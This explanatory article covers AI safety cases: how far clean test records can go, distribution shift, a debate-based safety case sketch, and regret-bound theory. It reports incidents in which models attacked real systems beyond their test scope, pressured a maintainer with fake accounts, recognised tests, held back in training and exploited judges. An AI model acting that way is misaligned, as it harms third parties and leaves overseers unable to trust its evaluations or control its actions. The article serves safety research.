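# Safety arguments that alignment theory could make possible

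## What a safety case must show and where testing falls short

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. Developers face this problem in practice every few months, when they must decide whether a new system is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release. They rely mostly on tests, monitoring and limits on what the system can access. Alignment theorists, who work more with definitions and proofs than with particular products, hope to also supply mathematical reasons to expect that a system will behave as intended. Such reasons would naturally belong in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given setting.

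Safety cases are much older than their use in AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers now write them for aircraft, cars and high-rise buildings. AI researchers often borrow the definition in a British defence standard, which is quoted in *Safety cases at AISI*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced AI. The standard asks for a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment", so a case for a model that answers questions in a chat window does not carry over to the same model with a command line and an internet connection.

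### Claim, argument, evidence

Suppose a developer tests how well a model can break into computers by having it attack a practice network of virtual machines. A small safety case for that test might run as follows.

- Claim: the test will harm no computer outside the practice network.
- Argument: the model can harm an outside computer only by sending data to it; every route out of the network passes through one gateway; the gateway drops all outgoing traffic.
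- Evidence: the gateway's configuration file, and the log of a probe that tried to reach outside addresses from within the network just before the test, and failed.

People tend to skip the argument. Without it, a reviewer has only a file and a log, and has to guess why they matter or what else would have to be true for the claim to hold. Feakins and colleagues find this fault in one published framework for AI cyber risk, which links evidence directly to a claim without explaining how it supports the claim.

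Steps like the one about the gateway do fail. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's model Claude broke into real third-party systems during the company's cybersecurity tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A probe from inside would presumably have shown that the step was false.

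A case for a whole product has many more claims. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers first describe everything they want to deploy, then list the outcomes they could not accept, then justify their assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model's weights. Next, they break the deployment into subsystems and estimate the risk from each one alone and from their interactions. The top claim is that the chance of a catastrophe during a stated period is below some threshold, for which the paper gives 0.1% as an example.

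### Inability, control, trustworthiness, deference

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments that could support such a claim into four kinds, and explain them with the example of a robber and a diamond. The diamond might be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a credible security firm says it is safe (deference).

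An inability argument relies on a red team, a group whose job is to attack the system. The team lists ways in which the model, or someone using it, could cause the harm. It then designs harmless proxy tasks that anyone able to cause the harm in those ways could also do, and trains the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. If the model still fails, and the training would have brought out any hidden skill, the model probably cannot cause the harm either. The argument also depends on the red team having thought of roughly as many ways to cause the harm as a real attacker would.

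Control arguments have the same structure but add restrictions on the model. The developer assumes the model is pursuing its best available plan to cause harm and shows that a sandbox or monitoring system would stop it.

Both kinds of argument depend on the model lacking some capability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that once a system is about as capable as the human experts on the red team, their failure to find an attack no longer shows that the system would fail to find one. The case must then rely on trustworthiness, the claim that the system could do harm but will not. A deference argument, in which an AI adviser vouches for other systems, postpones the problem because the adviser needs its own trustworthiness argument.

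Most of the theoretical proposals would contribute to arguments about trustworthiness, for which Clymer and colleagues expect developers to need fundamental research advances. The usual argument today is that the system behaved well wherever people could reliably judge its behaviour, and that it will keep behaving well in use. Testing can support the first claim, but the second needs more than testing.

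### Who has committed to safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

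Anthropic and Google DeepMind made their commitments earlier. UK AISI noted in 2024 that Anthropic's draft rules for more dangerous models included "affirmative cases", and that Google DeepMind required a safety case with red-team validation at one of its levels of protection. Feakins and colleagues still count both companies' frameworks among those that include safety cases, but they doubt that the AI versions deserve the name. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system, while the AI literature mostly describes a justification that developers write once the model exists. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly mainly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and only in small part because test planes did not crash.

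For trained neural networks the test flights are most of the story, so it matters how much a clean record can support.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Let $p$ be the chance that a system fails on one randomly drawn trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Now ask how large $p$ could be before a clean record becomes a one-in-twenty surprise:

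$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure with more than 95% probability. So $3/n$ is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure. (For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.)

A test that finds no failures therefore doesn't rule out a low failure rate. In April 2026, UK AISI reported on tests of whether models would continue acts of sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Zero cases in 300 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of 1%.

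If a system will perform a million actions during the period, any one of which could cause the catastrophe, its failure rate per action must stay below about one in a billion to keep the total risk under the 0.1% threshold. To support that rate by testing alone, the developer needs three billion trials without a failure, or 3,000 for every action the system will take in deployment. This ratio is the same however many actions the system takes.

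Clymer and colleagues use the term "black swans" for the failures that slip through this gap, which are too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to turn up in use. Their remedy is redundancy, as with a car that has separate brakes on each wheel. Suppose a catastrophe requires three systems to fail together, such as an agent and two watchdog models. If each fails at most once in a thousand trials and the failures are independent, all three will fail together at most about once in a billion trials. Checking each system's failure rate would take only about 3,000 trials without a failure. But the failures might not be independent. One jailbreak (an input that makes a model break its rules) might disable all three models, the agent might find an argument that fools both watchdogs, or all three might be waiting for the same opportunity. Testing directly for joint failures at a rate of one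 in a billion would again take three billion trials. Clymer and colleagues instead propose listing the possible causes of joint failure and arguing against each, though they acknowledge that it is hard to know when the list is complete.

The bound also assumes that somebody notices each failure. If graders catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles to $6/n$. When Anthropic first searched for break-ins, it covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a batch of tests that also had internet access, and the fourth incident was in that batch.

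### When use differs from the tests

The bound so far assumes that the trials are random draws from the situations the system meets in use. Under a distribution shift, the test situations differ from those in use, and the bound no longer holds. Suppose that one request in a hundred in real use is of a kind the tests never included. The system could fail on every one of those requests and still pass every test, so no number of clean trials can bring the bound on the overall failure rate below 1%. If the tests did include such requests, but ten times too rarely, the bound can be ten times too low.

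Some of these shifts are almost inevitable. Users collectively spend far more effort on jailbreaks than evaluators can. Systems tested for an hour may run for weeks in deployment, and their behavior may drift. Clymer and colleagues recommend staged deployment, in which the developer gradually widens use while monitoring the failure rate. This should catch failures that become more common gradually, but it gives little protection against systems that behave well until they have a real opportunity to misbehave.

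A model that can tell a test from real use creates a distribution shift between them, no matter how carefully the evaluators matched the two. The best evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when AISI was giving Claude Mythos 5 exercises in which it had to steal protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The incident caused no real-world harm.

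AISI's researchers then replayed the incident offline (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They edited the summary of earlier work that the model uses to resume a long task, adding facts which indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such edits, the model more often than not said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it still went ahead with the attack in every sample with sixteen edits, and in 3 of 25 samples when the summary included a section headed DO NOT ATTACK. A safety case based on the model's answers to questions would have drawn its trials from the wrong population, because the model behaved differently when questioned than it did during long tasks.

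The same team built 100 simulated scenarios to see how other models behaved. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. Later Anthropic models did so far less often, in 1% of runs for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The drop may reflect better alignment, but the later models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that attacks 20% of the time when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test, would have a measured attack rate of 1% if it recognised 95% of tests. Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement came from models recognising tests, partly because they could count only the suspicions that models wrote down in their reasoning.

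A model's suspicion that the setting is fake can also raise the measured rate of bad behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, and in 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have thought that nothing real was at stake. That offers little reassurance, because in the Anthropic incidents the model had been told that it was in a simulation, but the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the setting is fake.

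More realistic tests help for a while. In April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues produced test transcripts that the models under test could not reliably distinguish from real deployment (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Months later, Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of their replay of the incident because it recognized the simulation too often. Evaluators would have to make tests convincing again for every generation of models, while models get better at detecting them.

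### What theory might add

An aircraft engineer can say why a wing will hold under a load that nobody has tried, because there is a theory of wings. Nothing comparable exists for trained networks. The theoretical proposals are attempts at pieces of one, and each would give a safety case a premise that does not rest on sampling alone:

- An asymptotic guarantee would show that a system which does well enough at its training objective must be approximately honest or aligned; one published safety case sketch, built on debate between AI systems, relies on such a guarantee.
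- Regret bounds would cap how much worse a learner does, summed over time, than the best policy in some comparison class, even when the learner cannot model the whole world around it.
- Results about traps, the mistakes from which a learner can never recover, would show that it avoids them while it is still learning.
- Formal corrigibility would mean a proof that an agent accepts shutdown and correction and does nothing to prevent, provoke or evade them.
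- From a network's weights, researchers would deduce a mechanistic estimate of its behaviour, possibly including the chance of failures too rare to sample.
- Given an explicit mathematical model of the world, a proof would show that a system's outputs never lead to effects that a written specification forbids.
- Theorems about natural latents, variables that different observers of the same system should all arrive at, would guarantee that an AI's concepts match ours.

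In 2024 UK AISI counted it as an open disagreement whether asymptotic and formal proofs can scale to frontier models at all, and noted that most frontier developers were not using them. General optimism or pessimism about mathematics does not settle that. Each proposal has to answer four questions:

1. What exactly would the premise say?
2. What does it assume?
3. How would someone check it on a particular system?
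4. What harm would it rule out?

If a system passes $n$ trials without a failure, its failure rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the situations of real use, and that the grader misses nothing. The result is easy to check, since anyone with access can run the tests and count the failures, but it rules out only harms common enough to appear in $n$ trials. Compared with this baseline, theoretical premises would mostly rule out rarer harms but be harder to check. A theorem about every learner of a certain kind supports the safety case for a particular network only once somebody has shown that the network is of that kind.

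## How a theorem becomes part of a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), published by UK AISI, is a detailed attempt to build a safety case around a theorem. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, somewhat better than people do. Staff send a question to an offline datacentre, where the agent runs for perhaps 12 hours and does one or two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the staff then reset the datacentre. The main harm to rule out is sabotage, such as a paper with faked results. People cannot judge the agent's work efficiently on their own, so the safety case must give another reason to trust it. Buhl and colleagues describe their sketch as the first to use theory about training as its central evidence, and they concede that nobody could yet make a strong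 case from it.

### The debate game and the four claims

The theory concerns debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, argue about whether an answer is correct. A judge decides, and training rewards the winner. To save the judge's time, the debaters break the claim into subclaims, pick one to dispute, and repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough to judge directly. A dispute about a large change to a program might narrow to one function, then to one library call, then to the installed version of the library, which a person can look up.

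The sketch's asymptotic guarantee is that an agent good enough at this game must be mostly honest. The argument has four claims, and theorems can support only parts of them.

| Claim | What a theorem could support | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the game | Debaters with realistic computing power can play such an equilibrium | This training run found it |
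| 2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong on only a small fraction of questions | Debate gives the same answers as an exhaustive argument would | The judges are right about the small subclaims |
| 3. The error rate does not grow in deployment | Continued retraining bounds the total loss | The developer retrains every copy often enough |
| 4. The setting tolerates the errors that remain | Little beyond arithmetic | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and the datacentre is isolated |

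### Claim 1: training found the equilibrium

In an equilibrium, neither debater could do better by changing only its own policy. Training can also settle at a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help but some very different policy would. Buhl and colleagues have little theory to rule this out. They note that fast algorithms can find equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table, but a game between language models is too large for that. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to this kind of theory.

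*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) provides some evidence that debate training converges. The researchers trained one model to play both sides of a simple debate about mathematics problems, in which Alice offers a solution, Bob criticises it and a weaker model judges. They then matched Alice and Bob against each other's earlier and later versions. After about 40% of the training run, neither was consistently improving, and they did not seem to be cycling through the same strategies. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up. Without Bob, it peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while Alice learned to impersonate the judge in its solutions. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

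A plateau like this would also appear if the model were holding back. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that successfully resisted reinforcement learning this way on biosecurity and AI research tasks. Claim 1 therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards from strategies it has not tried. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of such a guarantee a major gap and offer only early ideas for filling it. One is to use ARC's estimates of a network's behaviour to predict why training converged. Another is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly drops, Alice was probably not holding back. But the sketch trains one system to play both sides, so Bob might be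 holding back as well.

Kenton and colleagues found that training overrode an instruction in Alice's prompt to give wrong answers. They consider this a mild test because a prompted model may have no goal of its own to protect.

### Claim 2: equilibrium play is mostly correct

Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule on every branch. Claim 2 holds if debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure and the procedure's answers are true.

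The main threat to the first part is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number $x$ is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She splits the numbers from 2 up to the square root of $x$ into 100 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know from a fast test that $x$ is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factor. If Bob has to point to the false subclaim, he will almost certainly lose, even though he is right that $x$ is not prime.

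*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only gives each subclaim a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets on whether Bob's number is too high or too low. In the example, Bob gives each interval a 1% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know which interval contains it either, so she will probably bet on one where Bob is off by only one percentage point, and earn almost nothing.

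The theorem covers equilibria in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers more than $1-5\varepsilon$ of the questions correctly, provided that she can answer the subclaims and the argument is stable. An argument has stability $s$ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $p$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $s \cdot p$. Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so $s = 4$. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one bad study is enough, so $s = 50$. When Alice has only unstable arguments, she may lose even with a correct answer, but she still doesn't win with a wrong one.

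The theorem also determines how close to equilibrium the debaters must be shown to be in claim 1. Their payoffs must be within $\varepsilon/s^{d+1}$ of the best they could achieve, where $d$ is the number of rounds. For 95% correct answers with $s = 4$ and five rounds, that is about 2.4 millionths, on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1. A flat training curve is far from enough to show that the payoffs are this close. The theorem also requires that Alice be unable to answer the subclaims on at most the same fraction of questions, and that the argument be unstable on at most that fraction.

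*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer, less delicate protocol. Alice states an answer to every subclaim, and Bob first checks how many errors it would take to overturn the conclusion. If the argument is too sensitive, Alice loses at once, as she would with the 100 intervals. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with weights chosen so that a false claim leads to a false subclaim with probability at least $1/s$. After $d$ rounds, the judge catches a false answer with probability at least $1/s^d$. With $s = 4$ and five rounds, that is 1 in 1,024, so the judge would need about 4,700 debates to catch it with 99% probability.

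This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier one was an average over many. Honest play is also the best strategy whatever the opponent does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training easier. Buhl and colleagues had hoped that a better protocol might not need stability. Li and colleagues largely ruled this out by proving that no protocol for arguments broken up in this way can work with substantially fewer than $s^d$ questions to the judge if it treats human judgment as a black box. These protocols will probably remain unable to handle long proofs, where one false step ruins the result, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a proof assistant check mathematical subclaims instead.

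These theorems define the correct answer as the one that human judgment of the subclaims would support, so they don't show that the judges are right. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They also see a risk in using a model that imitates people as the judge in training.

Recent evidence suggests that people benefit from debate more than models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and a weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%. Model judges did not improve consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges read whole debates,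 so the figures don't measure how well anyone would judge the small subclaims at the end of a recursive debate. Still, 57.6% accuracy on a question with two options is far below what the theorems assume of a judge.

Debaters also learn to exploit a judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, Bob's critiques kept getting longer and the judge sided with Bob on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it also cut short some explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to end in this kind of exploitation by default.

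The judge in a debate may not need to read much. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate about the output of a logic circuit. Alice writes down the value at every gate, Bob points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that gate. For a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't help against obfuscated arguments.

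### Claim 3: errors do not grow in deployment

A model that behaved well in training may change when its inputs change, or because it was only pretending. Buhl and colleagues' answer is to never stop training. Debate evaluates every answer and action in deployment, and the developer retrains the model every $k$ steps. In a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions can do much damage, this gives a regret bound. If the training objective is perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most

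$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

where $\rho$ is the most that any single decision can cost, $k$ is the number of steps before the next retraining, $T$ is the total number of steps, and the $O$ hides a constant factor. The loss grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

With an imperfect objective, which leaves an error rate $\varepsilon'$ even in equilibrium, the bound becomes $O(\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho \varepsilon' T)$. The second term's average per step doesn't shrink as $T$ grows. Ignoring constants, if $k = 10$ and the error rate is 1%, each term equals the loss from 10,000 worst-case decisions after a million steps. After 100 million steps, the first term has grown to 100,000 such decisions and the second to a million. If a single decision could be catastrophic, $\rho$ would be so large that the bound would be useless.

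### Claim 4: the setting tolerates the errors

Nobody knows which errors will remain, so Buhl and colleagues assume that each one is as harmful as it could be. They argue that sabotaging a paper would take a minimum number of bad actions in one run, and that the agent's error rate is too low to produce that many.

An average error rate does not quite support this, because the errors could be concentrated in a few runs. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, sabotage requires 30 bad ones, and the error rate is 1%. If errors were independent, fewer than one run in a million would contain 30. But an agent that behaves perfectly in two runs out of three and takes 30 bad actions in the third also has an error rate of 1%. Resetting the datacentre prevents plans that stretch over several runs, but it does not prevent sabotage within a single run. Retraining might interrupt the agent partway, if debate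 catches the early errors and $k$ is small. A guarantee for each question, like the one from Li and colleagues, would help more.

The claim also relies on the datacentre being offline, and a misconfiguration made that assumption false in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can stay honest and on task and still do harm by disclosing information in the transcript that it should not.

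### Doubt about the argument itself

Every premise in the sketch could be wrong, including the proved ones. The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described how such doubt limits any claim that a risk is tiny:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{unsound})\,P(\text{unsound})$$

Suppose a proof bounds the chance of harm at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of harm if it is. The possibility of a flaw adds a one in a thousand chance of harm, so the total is about one in a thousand. Tightening the bound to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

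A 1% chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. An earlier preprint of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed it. A proof assistant would presumably have rejected the faulty proof, but it could not have checked whether real research questions have stable arguments. An argument is also unsound if an assumption is false, and the sketch needs all four of its claims to be true. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the argument would have a 66% chance of being sound.

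The developer can shrink the second term by lowering the chance that a failure of the argument leads to harm. If monitoring and restrictions that don't depend on the debate argument cut that chance from 10% to 1%, the total in the first example falls to about one in ten thousand. Buhl and colleagues also suggest combining debate with independent arguments, such as those based on tests and studies of the model's internals.

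### The safety engineers' criticism

A safety engineer first asks which hazards the developer has found and what it has done about each. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should grow out of this work. The developer eliminates a hazard where it can, reduces it where it cannot, and records who accepts the risk that remains. Under British regulation, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. They warn that without this process, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without scrutiny.

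Their complaint about cases written only once the model exists applies less to the debate sketch than to cases built on tests, because the sketch is about how to train the system and calls for retraining and checking throughout deployment. It covers hazards in less depth. It lists three ways the agent could cause harm (sabotaged papers, malicious code and escape from the datacentre) but works through only the first. It relies on expert threat modelling to show that the list is complete.

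Feakins and colleagues also expect formal methods to struggle with large neural networks, since there are long-standing doubts about using them on much simpler software. The debate theorems partly avoid this problem because they are about the game, not any particular network. But claim 1 still faces it, because the developer has to show that a network with billions of weights is playing close to the equilibrium.

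## Regret bounds for learners that cannot model the whole world

The debate sketch used a regret bound for one step of its argument. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a small research group called the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), would like such bounds to support most of a safety argument. Kosoy's programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, starts from a mathematical definition of an agent as something that has goals, learns a model of the world and uses it to make long-term plans. Kosoy hopes to prove that any agent of a stated kind, starting from a stated prior (its initial probabilities for the hypotheses it considers), achieves its user's goals nearly as well as possible. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy describes the aim as proving that alignment protocols work under clear assumptions.

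A complete proof might not be necessary. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy compared the goal to cryptography, which relies on unproven conjectures with very strong evidence behind them.

### Regret

Suppose a learner chooses between two slot machines $T$ times, and each machine pays either 0 or 1. If the better machine pays $\mu^*$ on average and the learner receives $r_t$ in round $t$, its regret compared with always playing the better machine is

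$$R_T = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Some regret is unavoidable, because the learner has to try the worse machine to learn that it is worse. If the average payouts differ by $\Delta$, telling the machines apart takes about $1/\Delta^2$ tries, each losing $\Delta$, for a total loss of about $1/\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is too small for the learner to detect, it loses at most $\Delta T$. The worst case is $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, where these two losses are equal and the regret is about $\sqrt{T}$.

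Ignoring constant factors, a bound that grows with the square root of the number of rounds allows a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. After 1,000,000 rounds it allows 1,000, or 0.001 per round. The bound doesn't restrict when the losses happen or how concentrated they are, so most theorems of this kind also assume that no brief mistake does too much harm. Learners that can make irreversible mistakes need other guarantees.

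### When the truth is outside the prior

A Bayesian learner spreads its initial belief over a set of hypotheses and updates on what it sees. The standard guarantees assume realizability, meaning the true environment is one of those hypotheses. Under this assumption, the learner's predictions eventually match what happens, at least for the policy it follows, but they may never do so if the assumption fails.

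In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) describes a learner that predicts coin flips. It assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed bias, with all biases equally likely at first. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. The real sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. After the eight tails, the learner has seen 5 heads in 15 flips and gives heads a probability of 6/17, or 35%, but the next 16 flips are all heads. These raise the probability to 67%, and the following 32 flips are all tails.

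If the learner always bets on the side it estimates is more likely, it loses roughly the first third of every run, or about 350,000 of the first million flips. Always betting that the last outcome will repeat would lose about 20. The learner's regret against that rule grows in proportion to $T$, so more data doesn't reduce its average regret per flip. The learner still becomes more confident, and after a million flips its 95% interval for the coin's bias is only about 0.2 percentage points wide.

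Adding the simple rule to the prior would fix this example, but an agent cannot hold a complete model of a world larger than itself. Other agents make the problem worse. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may itself lie outside the class, and if one player uses such a strategy, the other player's assumption is false.

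Low regret on every hypothesis in a class does not guarantee low regret outside it. Matolcsi (2023) shows this in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* with a policy for slot machines. The policy plays a bad action for as long as the observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the good action once the pattern breaks. Slot machine results are independent from turn to turn, so the pattern breaks quickly and the policy wastes only about two turns on average. In an environment where the observations always alternate, it plays the bad action forever. Matolcsi concedes that the example is contrived and that ordinary training might never produce such a policy.

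When a learner cannot model the whole world, learning theorists usually turn to agnostic guarantees, which assume nothing about the environment and ensure only that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy on some list. Kosoy and Pathak argue that these are hard to get beyond supervised learning. In bandit problems (repeated choices, such as which slot machine to play), the regret can grow with the square root of the number of strategies. With a million strategies, such a bound is uninformative for the first million rounds.

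### Beliefs as sets of distributions

Kosoy's alternative is infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed with Alex Appel. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple, because every hypothesis they consider is computationally simple. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave parts of the world undescribed. For each action, it gives a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. The outcome may come from any distribution in the set, and that distribution can change each time and depend on the agent's past behaviour. A household robot might have precise probabilities for how a cup slides across a table, but only a wide set of distributions for what the people in the room will do.

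The agent values each action by its worst case over the set and takes the action with the highest value. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a simple example with two actions. Each pays 1 with some probability and otherwise 0. The agent knows only that this probability is between 0.3 and 0.7 for action 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for action 2. The probabilities may change every round, and an opponent may be choosing them. The values are

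$$v(1) = \min_{0.3 \le p \le 0.7} p = 0.3, \qquad v(2) = \min_{0.4 \le p \le 0.8} p = 0.4$$

so the agent takes action 2 and can count on an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent first has to turn the intervals into exact probabilities. If it treats every value in them as equally likely, it expects 0.5 from action 1 and 0.6 from action 2, and makes the same choice. If its prior is concentrated near 0.7 for action 1 and 0.4 for action 2, it takes action 1, which may pay only 0.3. Compared with the better action in each round, action 2 can lose at most $0.7 - 0.4 = 0.3$ per round, while action 1 can lose $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$.

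Worst-case choice also protects against an opponent who can predict the agent. In another of Gelb's examples, Omega asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and Bob wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. Bob is a Bayesian who thinks the bet is fair, so he expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega knows how Bob will answer and picks a question he will get wrong, if there is one. Bob wins only when he would have answered both questions correctly, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian agent's set of distributions includes some in which Omega picks questions this way. Every bet then has a negative worst case, so the agent declines.

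If an agent updates a set of distributions only by conditioning each one on what it sees, a plan that looked best beforehand may stop looking best halfway through, even when nothing surprising has happened. To prevent this, the full theory gives each distribution an offset, which is the expected reward from possibilities the agent has ruled out. If a distribution gave a 50% chance to a branch with an expected reward of 0.8, and the agent learns that it is not in that branch, the offset goes up by 0.4.

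Regret needs a new definition too. The comparison is now with someone who knows the true hypothesis $h^*$ but not what the environment will pick from its sets:

$$R_T = T V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right], \qquad V^* = \max_{x} \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[r]$$

In the example with two actions, $V^*$ is 0.4 and the agent has nothing to learn. Now suppose it also considers a second hypothesis, that action 1 always yields a reward with probability at least 0.6. A learner with low regret must average nearly 0.6 if the second hypothesis is true and nearly 0.4 if only the first is true, and it has to learn from experience which case holds. Both hypotheses can be true, since each is only a partial description, and then the learner must come close to the higher guarantee.

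So infra-Bayesianism weakens realizability. Some hypothesis in the class must still be true, but it can specify very little about the world.

### What the theorems cover

The most general results are in Appel and Kosoy (2025), *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. They extend a quantity from classical learning theory called the decision-estimation coefficient. A good learner should always be either earning well or finding out which hypotheses are false. Roughly, the coefficient measures how much reward per round the learner must risk on hypotheses that it cannot yet distinguish from its current beliefs, to within some distance $\varepsilon$. The bound is

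$$R_T \le 2T \cdot \mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}$$

where $\beta$ limits the total error in the learner's predictions, $\alpha$ limits how much it overestimates its rewards, and $\delta$ is the chance that either limit fails. If the coefficient is proportional to $\varepsilon$, the first term grows like $\sqrt{\beta T}$.

The predictions come from a kind of betting market in which each hypothesis bets when it disagrees with the current odds. If the odds stayed wrong, a true hypothesis would end up with more money than the market contains, which is impossible. For a finite list of hypotheses, $\beta$ grows only with the logarithm of their number, so going from a thousand hypotheses to a million adds about 7. Appel and Kosoy also prove a partial converse. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm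 can achieve regret that grows like $T^p$ with $p$ below 1.

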